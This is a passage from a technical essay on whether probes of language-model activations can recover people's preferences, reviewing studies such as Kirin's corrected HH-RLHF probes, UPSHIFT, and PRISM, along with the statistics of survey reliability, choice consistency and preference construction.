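A good target would be people's ratings of how important it is that a model reflects their values. Participants disagree about this more than about factuality, with an average rating of 54 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 26. Researchers could run each person's chatbot conversations through an open model and train a probe to predict her rating. They should leave out the instructions she wrote for an AI model and her written feedback, because these may state the preference outright. All of a person's conversations should go in either the training set or the test set. With 300 people in the test set, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.06, so a correlation of 0.10 would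 be weak evidence. Rotating the split until every participant has been in the test set once would reduce the standard error to about 0.03.

The baseline should include topics and demographic answers as well as word counts. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants talked more about elections and travel, and that women and non-binary people talked more about gender, so a probe could predict a person's age or gender from the topics they discuss.

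PRISM can also be used to examine the limit on a probe's accuracy, because some participants opened with essentially the same question. One group that asked whether God exists included seven religious and seven non-religious people. Kirk and colleagues found that people still preferred different replies when the context was the same. A probe applied to the activations after such an opening message can't distinguish these people by what they asked, although it might after several more turns.

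Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025), in *PRIMEX*, collected data that would suit a different version of the test. They asked 858 US residents 30 opinion questions about food and medicine, economic inequality, and the country's future. Some of the answers are close to desires, such as whether a person favours the use of animals in research. For nine questions, respondents explained their answers in their own words. Respondents also completed an 18-question survey of their worldview, which covered how safe or dangerous they consider the world.

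The researchers gave language models information about a respondent and asked them to predict her other opinions, without reading the models' activations. With demographics alone, GPT-4o was right 42.4% of the time. Adding her answers to the nine explained questions raised this to 45.2%, and adding her explanations raised it to 48.1%. With the same additions, Mistral 7B, an open model that researchers could probe, went from 42.4% to 44.4% and then 46.2%. A probe on Mistral's activations could use the same explanations, with word counts, demographics and the nine answers as baselines.

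Such a study should report accuracy for different kinds of people, because a model's default assumptions fit some people better than others. When given only demographics, both models were somewhat more accurate for respondents who saw the world as good, with a correlation of 0.15. More information about each respondent weakened this pattern. Some explanations made the predictions worse, and the most useful ones were on average more than twice as long as the least useful.

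A stricter test would use explanations about one subject to predict opinions on another, so that a probe couldn't succeed by matching related statements. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues tried this with prompts, giving GPT-4o ten of each respondent's opinions on food and medicine and asking it to predict their views on inequality and the country's future. It was right 39.8% of the time, and adding three written explanations raised its accuracy only to 40.2%. A probe might fail the same test because the explanations contain too little information about the respondent's other views.

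## Tests against what people choose

Researchers can also infer what someone wants from what she chooses. A choice can be better evidence than a survey answer because she may have to give something up to make it. But in the largest test so far of a probe against human choices, the probe predicts an average over many people, and research on individual users often relies on simulated users.

### A probe for preferred replies

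Kirin used HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies from an assistant. The two versions of each conversation differ only in that reply. Kirin ran both through Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times, and left the model's weights unchanged. The probes used activations averaged over each version's tokens.

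The main linear probe scores each reply and picks the higher-scoring one. A second readout, which Kirin calls the evaluator, is a small neural network with 4.7 million weights that takes both replies as input together. The first version of the paper reported very high scores for both readouts, but the third version, dated November 2026, withdraws those scores.

| Readout | Version 1, % | Version 2, % | Version 3, % |
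|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| Linear probe comparing two replies | 84.5 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| Linear probe labelling one reply at a time | 21.75 | 54.2 | 54.9 |

Two faults account for the errors in version 1, and a third made version 2's main linear probe look worse than it was.

The evaluator's 95.2% score came mostly from the order of the replies. Kirin had trained it with the replies in random order, but tested it with the preferred reply always first. When Kirin repeated the test on 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In about three-quarters of the pairs, it picked whichever reply came first.

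The evaluator's score for a pair is the sum of a part that depends on the replies and a bias towards the first reply, which averaged +1.26. If the evaluator undervalues the person's preferred reply by 0.5, the pair scores −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76 when that reply comes first. This is positive, so the test counts the pair as correct. With the order reversed, the score is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, and the evaluator picks the other reply. Taking half the difference between the two scores, (0.76 − 1.76) / 2 = −0.5, removes the effect of position and reveals the mistake. Scoring every pair in both orders this way gives an accuracy of 64.7%.

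Kirin's check for an order effect in version 1 missed a constant added to every score, because correlation ignores such constants. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. The constant also made the training curve misleading. The evaluator's accuracy seemed to peak at 95.2% after its second pass through the training data and then fall to 62.4% by the fifth, but when measured in both orders, it rose slowly from 63.7% to 65.3%.

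The linear probe's 84.5% came from leakage between training and test data. Kirin had made two examples from each pair of replies by subtracting one reply's activations from the other's, in both directions, and had then split the examples at random. Many test examples were therefore training examples with the sign reversed. Reversing an example's sign also reverses the probe's score, so a probe that had memorised one example got the reversed one right too. This advantage disappeared after Kirin put both examples from each pair on the same side of the split.

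The other linear probe scored below chance because of leakage. It labelled single replies as chosen or rejected, and for 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data. The two replies came from the same conversation but had opposite labels, so a probe that recognised the conversation tended to give the wrong label.

Version 2 fixed the split but cut long conversations to their first 384 tokens. Because the two versions of a conversation differ only at the end, this made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and another 34 were already identical. The probe gave each of these 649 pairs a score of zero, which Kirin's scoring rule counted as an error. Giving these pairs half credit, as for a coin toss, adds about 4.1 percentage points and raises the score from 56.5% to 60.6%. Keeping the last 384 tokens instead also gives 60.6%. The 61.5% in version 3 comes from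 using only the activations after the model's fourth pass through its layers. This third control therefore raised a score that was too low and did not help correct the 84.5%.

### What 61.5% can mean

Simple rules do worse than the probes. On the linear probe's test pairs, picking the longer reply is right 51.8% of the time. Picking the reply whose activations have the larger norm, or overall size, is right 52.9% of the time, and a classifier that combines length and norm does no better. The linear probe beats that classifier by 8.6 percentage points, so length alone can't explain its score. But these rules ignore the words in the replies, and a text-only baseline like Garg's, which uses word counts, might score well above 53%.

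Version 1 also claimed that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, because a probe that compared two replies did much better than one that scored each reply separately. The corrected results don't support this claim, and a linear probe can't test it, since weighting the difference between two replies gives the same result as weighting each reply and subtracting. Kirin therefore trained two small neural networks. One scored each reply separately and was right 64.9% of the time, and the other took both replies together and was right 65.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so it remains unclear whether the model stores preference as a comparison.

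All these results come from one author, one family of models and one dataset. Kirin has corrected the paper twice, and explains each error and how to detect it in the third version. This makes the corrected figures more credible, but nobody else appears to have repeated the measurements.

Even a much higher score would not show that a probe had found one person's desire. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and paid many annotators to compare replies with those aims in mind, so their choices reflect the instructions as well as their own tastes. The probe can learn only what annotators tend to choose, because it receives a conversation and two possible endings but no record of the annotator's other choices.

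Disagreement between annotators also limits how accurate a probe can be. Suppose that for every pair, 65% of annotators would choose one reply and 35% the other. No probe could then be right more than 65% of the time on average, and Kirin's evaluator would already be close to that limit. If the same 35% of annotators were always in the minority, a probe that close to the limit would be wrong about nearly every choice they made.

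### Corrections from simulated users

Some researchers try to capture how users differ. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the corrections people make when a chatbot's first answer isn't what they wanted. A user who keeps writing "make it shorter" may prefer short answers in general, even if she never says so.

For each past conversation *s*, the researchers record the model's activations during its first answer, *h*ₛ,before, and during an answer that follows the user's corrections, *h*ₛ,after. They average the differences over the user's *S* conversations:

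v = (1/S) Σₛ (hₛ,after − hₛ,before)

They add a small multiple of *v* to the activations while the model answers the user's new request. The method assumes that corrections usually move the answer towards what the user wants, and that changes due to the topic cancel out over many conversations.

The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users, each based on a real person's public LinkedIn profile. For each user, a language model played the person in 60 conversations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then compared answers on ten new topics on that person's behalf. The researchers converted its verdicts to Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. With the best settings, Qwen3-8B's average rating rose from 1364 to 1605. By the usual formula, a gap of 241 points means that the adjusted answer would win about 80% of the time:

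1 / (1 + 10^(−241/400)) ≈ 0.80

Answers adjusted with the user's own direction also beat answers adjusted with another user's, but by much less. The advantage was 32 to 72 points for Qwen3-8B and 37 to 105 points for Qwen3-32B, or a win rate of 55% to 65%. The comparison covered only five target users, but if the result holds for the rest, most of the improvement over the unadjusted model would come from changes that suit nearly everyone, such as greater detail. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the user-specific direction, but their own control only partly supports this. Reversing the direction made the answers much worse, but this would also happen if the direction were the same for all users.

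Language models, not real people, wrote the corrections and judged the answers. The LinkedIn profiles list jobs and education but not how their owners like a chatbot to answer, so the model writing the corrections had to invent these preferences. The judge then used the same profile. If both models associate accountants with a liking for tables, the method can learn to prefer tables and score well even if the real accountant would have chosen something else.

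### Steering with real participants

In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on 14 people. They trained linear probes to separate pairs of contrasting replies written by GPT-4o, such as budget and luxury recommendations, and used the probes' weights as directions for changing a chatbot's activations. Participants first rated their own preferences from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from −100 (for example, entirely budget) to 100 (entirely luxury).

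The participants then used three chatbots that set the strength of the change in different ways. In one, they moved a slider. In another, they repeatedly chose between two replies, and the software narrowed the range after each choice. The last adjusted the strength itself during the conversation, using separate software to judge whether a message sounded dissatisfied and in which direction the user wanted the replies to change.

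| How the chatbot set the strength | On the same side as the self-rating | Average distance from the self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 86% | 27.8 |
| Choices between two replies | 86% | 41.4 |
| Tone and content of messages | 57% | 50.1 |

With 14 participants, 86% is 12 people and 57% is eight, and eight is barely more than guessing would give. A few choices therefore identified the general direction of most participants' self-rated preferences, but not their strength. One participant's choices gave a score of −75, a strong preference for budget options, yet in the conversation he asked for diamond studs and designer brands.

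The slider result suggests that agreement with people's earlier ratings may have a low ceiling. Even though participants chose the settings directly, two of the 14 first set the slider on the opposite side from their own earlier rating. Bo and colleagues saw many participants change their minds during a task, so a probe could disagree with the rating and still be right about what the person wanted by then.

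The researchers also measured how closely each chatbot message reflected the participant's self-rating. The correlation was 0.59 when the participant's choices set the steering strength, 0.46 when a slider set it, and 0.03 for an ordinary chatbot without steering. Each data point is a message instead of a person, so the reported p-values overstate the certainty of these results. Software scored the messages by their similarity to Yelp reviews, and the participants didn't confirm that the recommendations suited them. They did rate their satisfaction, and only the chatbot based on choices scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

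In this study, the researchers take a preference from a slider, a choice or a message and write it into the model as a direction, whereas Kirin's study decodes a preference from activations. The researchers' results show that such a direction can bring a chatbot's recommendations closer to what people say they like, but not whether the model had represented that preference by itself.

### Recorded choices from PRISM

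*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, comes closer to testing an individual's own choices. Diaconescu used pairs of replies that PRISM participants had rated to find four directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, for toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats, and then gave each participant a personal mixture of the four. One version of the mixture was based on the toxicity of the replies the participant had disliked, and the other on a statistical model fitted to 26,762 choices by all the participants.

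To test a mixture, Diaconescu added it to the model's activations and checked whether the reply the participant preferred gained more probability than the rejected one. It did in 59.9% of 197 cases with the mixture based on dislikes and 55.3% with the one based on choices. The rate was 54.3% with a single direction for the whole population, and chance is 50%.

The standard error of each figure is about 3.6 percentage points, so the personal mixtures aren't reliably better than the shared direction. The 59.9% is nearly three standard errors above chance, but it is the best result from several steering strengths, which exaggerates it. Diaconescu fitted the weights of the choice-based mixture to the complete choice history and describes no held-out portion, so the tested choices may have helped determine the weights. That would inflate the score, as the leak did in Kirin's first version.

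Real people made the choices in this test, but none of them saw a steered reply, so the thesis can't show whether they would have liked one.

| Study | Whose preferences | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin | Many annotators, pooled | Their recorded choices |
| Wang and colleagues | 40 simulated users | A language model with the user's profile |
| Bo and colleagues | 14 real people | Self-ratings made beforehand, and satisfaction afterwards |
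| Diaconescu | Real PRISM participants | Their recorded choices, without showing them new replies |

In a stronger test, researchers could estimate a direction from a person's past conversations, then ask her to choose between two answers to a new question, one adjusted with her own direction and the other with a stranger's. The answers would be unlabeled and in random order. If participants preferred the answer adjusted with their own direction 55% of the time, the lower end of the range in the simulated study, researchers would need about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Forty people judging ten topics each would supply only 400 choices, and choices by the same person aren't fully independent.

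### Lawmakers and their votes

Elected politicians leave an unusually complete public record of their choices. Political scientists summarise the votes of members of the US Congress in a score called DW-NOMINATE, which places members who vote alike close together. Its main dimension runs from liberal to conservative.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted language models to write from the perspective of named lawmakers. They then trained linear probes to predict each lawmaker's score from the activations of attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Nourji (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.85 for Kim, Evans and Schein's best attention head and extends their method to the European Parliament.

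These probes predict something about particular people, and the labels come from what those people did. But a lawmaker's party already predicts most of her voting. Suppose, roughly as in recent Congresses, that two equally large parties have average scores 0.9 apart, and that members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 within each party. The correlation between party and score is then

0.45 / √(0.45² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.95

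Party alone can't give a perfect rank correlation, because it doesn't order the members within each group, but it would still reach about 0.87 if the two groups didn't overlap. On either measure, a probe that had learned only who was a Democrat and who was a Republican could match 0.85. To show that it had learned more, the probe would have to rank the members of a single party correctly.

A probe could also use fame as a shortcut. If outspoken members get more news coverage, the number of stories about a lawmaker could help predict how far she is from the centre. It wouldn't show whether she is on the left or the right, because both sides have famous members, but her party would. A fair baseline would therefore combine party, home state and news coverage. Researchers should also report results separately for obscure members, because their names may give the model little information.

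A language model may have learned a famous politician's reputation rather than her voting record. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), researchers repeatedly asked a language model which of two senators was more liberal or conservative, and turned the answers into a scale. The scale correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE, a measure based on roll-call votes, but was better at predicting people's judgements of the senators' ideology.

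The two scales differed on senators who vote against their party because they find its position too moderate. A left-wing senator who rejects a bill as too timid casts the same vote as a conservative who thinks it goes too far. DW-NOMINATE uses only the votes, so it moves the left-wing senator towards the centre. The language model's scale kept such senators at the extremes, which is probably closer to what they want. A probe that also placed them there would score worse when tested against the votes.

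*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) examines whether directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores also influence a model's behaviour on other tasks. This helps show whether the model uses the information, but not whether the information is accurate for any lawmaker.

### When the model makes the choices

Probes have predicted choices much more accurately when the chooser was the language model itself. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly gave a model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and let it complete one. By "preference" they mean which tasks the model tends to pick. They gave each task a score *μ* that best explained the choices. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula as

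P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means about 84%.

The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict a task's score from the model's activations when it processed that task alone. On new tasks, the correlation was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. For subjects absent from the training data, it was 0.83 and 0.87. They measured the training and test scores in separate runs, which prevents the kind of leak that affected Kirin's first version.

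The floor and ceiling for a probe's score are also clearer than in studies of people. The earlier report used about 15 comparisons per task for 10,000 tasks. Repeating the whole measurement gave scores that correlated at 0.94 with the originals, which sets the ceiling. On unfamiliar subjects, the probe reached 0.82, while the floor, a predictor based on a general representation of the task's text, reached 0.35. In the later paper, the probes also beat a stronger text-based predictor.

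Researchers can also change what the model chooses and check whether the probe's output changes too. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe switched from scoring harmless tasks higher to scoring harmful ones higher. The average difference, harmful minus harmless, went from −4.52 to +1.15. A text-based predictor given the same conversations still scored harmless tasks higher, though the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01. Adding the probe's direction to one task's activations and subtracting it from the other's moved Gemma's chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. The same method had no comparable effect on Qwen.

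Nobody can measure a traveller this way. Ranking 100 trips with 15 comparisons per trip would take 750 choices, since each comparison involves two trips. She would get tired, remember her earlier answers and perhaps start choosing for consistency. Researchers can give a model each comparison with no memory of the others, and they can reverse its preferences with a sentence.

The comparison with users is also limited because the probe reads the activations of the same model that makes the choices, so the model can't be wrong about some other person. The correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 show how well a linear probe can work when the labels are reliable and the information is inside the model, but the model may never have received information about a user's preference for, say, legroom.

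### What a choice leaves open

A choice depends on the available options. Suppose the traveller would pay up to 30 euros more for a wider seat. She takes the narrow seat if the wide one costs 50 euros extra, and the wide one if it costs 20 euros extra. Researchers who recorded only her choices would label her "price" in the first case and "comfort" in the second, although she values the wider seat at 30 euros both times. A probe that correctly decoded a mild preference for comfort would appear wrong about the first booking. Researchers need several choices at different prices to estimate the 30 euros.

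Some datasets also force people to choose between things they don't want. When an HH-RLHF annotator disliked both replies, the dataset still recorded one as preferred. Wang and colleagues let their simulated judge answer "both" or "neither", and these options would be just as useful with real people.

People also make mistakes, such as overlooking a baggage fee. If a probe is right about what people want with probability *a*, and people choose wrongly at random with probability *e*, the probe will match their choices with probability

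a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.80 and e = 0.10, this is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. As with surveys, random mistakes make a good probe look somewhat worse than it is, but mistakes with a common cause are more harmful. If a booking site hides the baggage fee, many thrifty travellers will choose the same expensive ticket, and a probe trained on their bookings may learn to associate thrifty messages with a taste for expensive tickets.

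Habit can also look like preference. A traveller may always book with the same airline because its website has stored her card, or take the first flight on the list without reading the rest. Randomizing the order of the flights would reveal whether she simply takes the first one, just as swapping the replies revealed the evaluator's bias. The effect of the stored card is harder to detect, because researchers would have to offer her the same flights on a website where every airline is equally easy to book.

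Finally, people often choose on someone else's behalf. Lawmakers vote with their constituents and party leaders in mind, and annotators follow the instructions of whoever pays them. In Bo and colleagues' study, participants rated their own taste for budget or luxury, but the task was to find a present for a friend who liked jewellery. Someone who loves luxury might ask for something modest if she thought an expensive gift would embarrass her friend. A chatbot that suggested cheap earrings would have interpreted her request correctly, but the comparison with her self-rating would count the suggestion as an error.

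## How far people agree with themselves

If the traveller ranks comfort first today and price first in two weeks, a probe that returns "comfort" both times will match only one of her answers. Researchers who surveyed her only the second time would count the probe as wrong. To judge a probe fairly, they need to know the retest consistency of their labels, which is how often people give the same answer when asked again, or how close their two answers are.

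### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose a survey answer X, such as a rating of comfort from 0 to 100, is the sum of what a person really wants, T, and a random error. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variation that comes from T:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

If people's wants stay the same and the errors on two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the first and second answers equals the reliability. A perfect probe would correlate more strongly with the first answers than the second answers do, because it would measure what people want without error. Its correlation with the first answers would be the square root of the reliability.

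Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, set out the correction for cases where both measures contain errors:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. Surveying more people doesn't remove it, as the textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), an audit of language models as survey respondents, cites a human retest figure of 0.78, pooled from published studies. If the labels are that reliable, a perfect probe would correlate with them at √0.78, or about 0.88. The limit in R², the measure Garg uses for his ceiling, is 0.78.

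The limit is probably lower for a single desire. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use the 0.78 as a reference for scores that each average several questions, about six in their own survey. The Spearman–Brown formula relates the reliability of such an average to the reliability ρ of one question. For six questions it is

6ρ / (1 + 5ρ) = 0.78

which gives ρ ≈ 0.37. A perfect probe would then correlate with the answer to one question at only √0.37, or about 0.61. The formula assumes that errors on different questions are unrelated. If a bad mood lowers all six answers at once, averaging helps less, and one question is more reliable than 0.37.

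Researchers can also use Spearman's formula in reverse, to estimate how well a probe would match error-free labels. If the self-reports had a reliability of 0.78, Soni and colleagues' correlation of 0.64 for valence would rise to about 0.72 (0.64 divided by the square root of 0.78). Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats several cautions from the psychologist Muchinsky. Corrected correlations aren't directly comparable with uncorrected ones, they don't suit significance tests, and the correction doesn't improve a measure's predictions. Corrected correlations also depend heavily on the reliability estimate. An observed correlation of 0.75 with an estimated reliability of 0.50 gives a corrected correlation of 1.06, which is impossible.

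### The ceiling on matching choices

When a label is a choice between two options, the calculation is different. Suppose people repeat a choice 80% of the time. Let c be the probability that a choice reflects the person's underlying preference, and suppose that mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions. A person repeats her choice if both choices reflect her preference or if both are mistakes:

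c² + (1 − c)² = 0.80

c = (1 + √(2 × 0.80 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.89

A probe that always identified the underlying preference would therefore match 89% of people's choices. People match their own earlier choices only 80% of the time, because they sometimes make a new mistake when they choose again.

This is a problem for a common way of reporting scores. Researchers who simulate survey respondents often divide a model's accuracy by people's retest consistency, so that 1.0 means the model predicts people as well as they repeat themselves (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026, *Synthetic Personalities*). In the example, the perfect probe would score 0.89 / 0.80, or 1.11, and a coin toss would score 0.63. A probe that matched 80% of choices would score 1.0, although it would be wrong about the underlying preference in 11% of cases. Reporting how far a probe gets from chance (50%) towards the ceiling (89%) would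 be clearer. This last probe gets about 77% of the way.

The 89% ceiling also assumes that everyone is equally prone to mistakes. Suppose that 60 of 100 travellers have firm preferences and always repeat their choice, while the other 40 choose at random. The repeat rate is again 80%, but now no probe can match more than 80% of choices. A repeat rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any ceiling from 80% to 89%. A third choice per person wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both 70% of people would pick the same option three times. With four choices, the figures would be 62% and 65% respectively, and researchers would need about 2,000 people to tell them apart reliably. Longer series of choices would make this easier.

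### Two to four weeks later

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports retest data from 2,058 US residents. Participants answered 500 questions in three surveys in early 2025. In a fourth survey, they answered 88 of those questions again, grouped into 17 tasks, two to about four weeks after first answering them.

The participants' average retest accuracy was 81.72%. For yes-or-no questions, this is the share of answers they repeated. Other questions give partial credit, so someone who moves from 6 to 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Because of the partial credit, random guessing would score 59.17%, and the participants' score was about 55% of the way from there to perfect repetition. They may have been more careful than most people, since they completed all four surveys and about a fifth of the 2,509 people who completed the first did not.

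Few of the repeated tasks concern desires. For example, participants estimated the height of the tallest redwood and judged a physician's decision to operate. The closest is a pricing task, in which they decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a randomly selected price. The average demand curves, which show what share of people would buy at each price, were almost identical in the two surveys. Similarly, in one scenario, 45.1% refused a risky vaccine the first time and 44.8% the second.

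These averages could be just as stable even if many people had changed their answers. Suppose 45 of 100 people refuse the vaccine. If 10 of them later accept it and 10 of the others later refuse, 45 people still refuse, but only 80 have repeated their answer. Preferences pooled over many people, like those in Kirin's study, can therefore look much steadier than one person's desire.

### Error or a change of mind

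When the traveller answers the same question differently in two surveys, she may have misread it once, or she may have hurt her back in between and now want something different. Two surveys aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but three can be, under some assumptions.

Suppose the correlation is 0.72 between the first and second surveys, 0.72 between the second and third, and 0.648 between the first and third. If random error were the only cause of disagreement, all three correlations would be equal. The lower figure over the longer gap suggests that some people's wants really changed. If the reliability is the same each time, and each change is unrelated to earlier ones, then

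reliability = (0.72 × 0.72) / 0.648 = 0.80

The wants themselves correlate at 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.90, from one survey to the next.

The highest correlation a probe can reach depends on when the labels are collected. A probe that perfectly measured what people wanted on the day of a survey could reach a correlation of √0.80, or about 0.89, with that survey. With the next survey, it could reach only 0.90 × 0.89, or about 0.80, even though it correctly measured what people wanted when they wrote their messages.

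Retests can also make labels look better than they are. Participants who remember their first answer may repeat it. Someone whose answer reflects social desirability bias may give the same answer in every survey, so the label is wrong even though the retests agree perfectly.

### When two measures of a want disagree

Researchers can look for such repeated errors by measuring the same preference in two ways. In the best-known example, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose one bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

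Of 173 participants, 127 (73%) named a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Few contradicted themselves the other way, by choosing the riskier bet and naming a higher price for the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so a lack of real stakes doesn't explain it.

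People also say they would pay more than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared hypothetical with actual payments in 28 studies. The median ratio was 1.35, and a few very high ratios pulled the average up to 2.60. At the median ratio, a traveller who would actually pay 30 euros for a wider seat would say she would pay about 40. If the seat cost 35 euros, a probe that predicted a purchase would match her statement but not her booking. Stated and actual payments could still be highly correlated despite such exaggeration.

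On social media, the conflict is between what people spend time on and what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what users would engage with, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

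Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, users would rate a random political tweet from the recent set above one from the algorithm's set about 55% of the time. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

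Milli and colleagues collected the ratings in one experiment and Twitter measured the time spent in another, so the study doesn't show individuals contradicting themselves about particular tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. But the results do show that a probe trained on engagement labels would favour different political tweets from one trained on survey answers.

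### Choices that people don't recognise

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

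In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with the kind of data that Kirin used. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot replies, then explained their choice on a separate page. On four trials per participant, that page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then, after a swap, praised the rejected reply for its accuracy, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

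Wu concludes that preference labels depend heavily on how researchers collect them. The experiment supports the narrower claim that people don't reliably remember or defend a choice between two unfamiliar texts. The page displayed only one reply, so participants couldn't compare it with the other, and some may have noticed the swap but not wanted to object. Wu found that some explanations fitted the original reply, which suggests a trace of the first choice remained. Nobody faced the same choice twice, so the 9% doesn't measure how consistently people choose when asked again.

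Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while Kirin's linear probe matched them 61.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of pairs, but a probe trained on the labels may well predict them better than a new group of people does. The probe may have learned some of the original annotators' habits.

### Is there a desire to decode?

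Researchers disagree about what these conflicts mean. On the traditional view, people have stable preferences, and every survey or choice measures them with some error. A single mismatch between a probe and a label is then weak evidence against the probe, because the label might be wrong. With enough labels per person, random errors average out, so a good probe should match the average better than it matches any one label.

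Random error can't explain why nearly all the reversals with bets went the same way. Someone who holds the traditional view can reply that naming a price draws attention to the amount a bet could win, which inflates the price of the riskier bet. That would make the price a biased measure of a real preference, but researchers would then need a reason to trust the choices more than the prices.

Many psychologists think instead that people construct preferences when asked for them. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Wu also cites studies in which the swaps changed later behaviour. People later chose the faces they had wrongly believed they chose the first time, and their voting intentions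 shifted after experimenters reversed their answers to political questions. The swaps should not have changed people's preferences so easily if those preferences had already been stable.

If preferences are constructed, a probe can't be right or wrong about what the traveller wants before anyone asks her. It can only predict her answer to a particular question, and researchers would have to specify the wording, the options and their order. A probe might correctly predict her ranking in a survey but fail to predict her choice when she sees actual seats and prices.

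How much people construct their answers when asked probably varies with the subject. People noticed between a third and half of the swaps in studies of moral attitudes, compared with 13% for faces. A traveller who has flown weekly for years may have a settled view of legroom but none about which of two unfamiliar chatbot replies is better. Asking the same question again later can help distinguish settled views from constructed ones, though a person may also construct the same answer each time.

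According to a third view, different measures capture different wants, and a person can hold several at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who keeps eating potato chips while hoping the host will move the bowl. They model such a person as two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking.

In the basic version of their model, a user reads posts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1 / (1 − q) posts on average. After that, each post has a probability p of triggering an impulse to read another, which adds p / (1 − p) posts on average. With q = 0.8, the reflective self benefits from five posts. If the designers switch to more tempting posts and p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the extra posts increase from one to nine. The average session grows from six posts to 14, but the reflective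 self still benefits from only five. Designers who treat session length as a sign of satisfaction would consider the change a success.

The model is purely theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. That is open to dispute, because a reflective answer can express prejudice or a wish to look good as well as considered judgement. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, the selection was less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

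If people do have several wants, a probe can be right about one and wrong about another. A probe trained on how long people read might describe their impulses accurately but their considered wishes badly. A probe's output can't fully match two labels that disagree. If survey answers and choices correlate at 0.2, a probe that matches both equally well can correlate with each at no more than √((1 + 0.2) / 2), or about 0.77.

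### Combining several measures

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to examine such disagreements. Researchers measure at least two traits with at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should agree even if the methods differ, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits that share a method.

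For the traveller, the traits could be wanting comfort and wanting flexible tickets, and the methods could be a survey, past bookings and a probe. The correlations below are invented.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Comfort: survey and bookings | 0.50 |
| Comfort: survey and probe | 0.45 |
| Comfort: bookings and probe | 0.40 |
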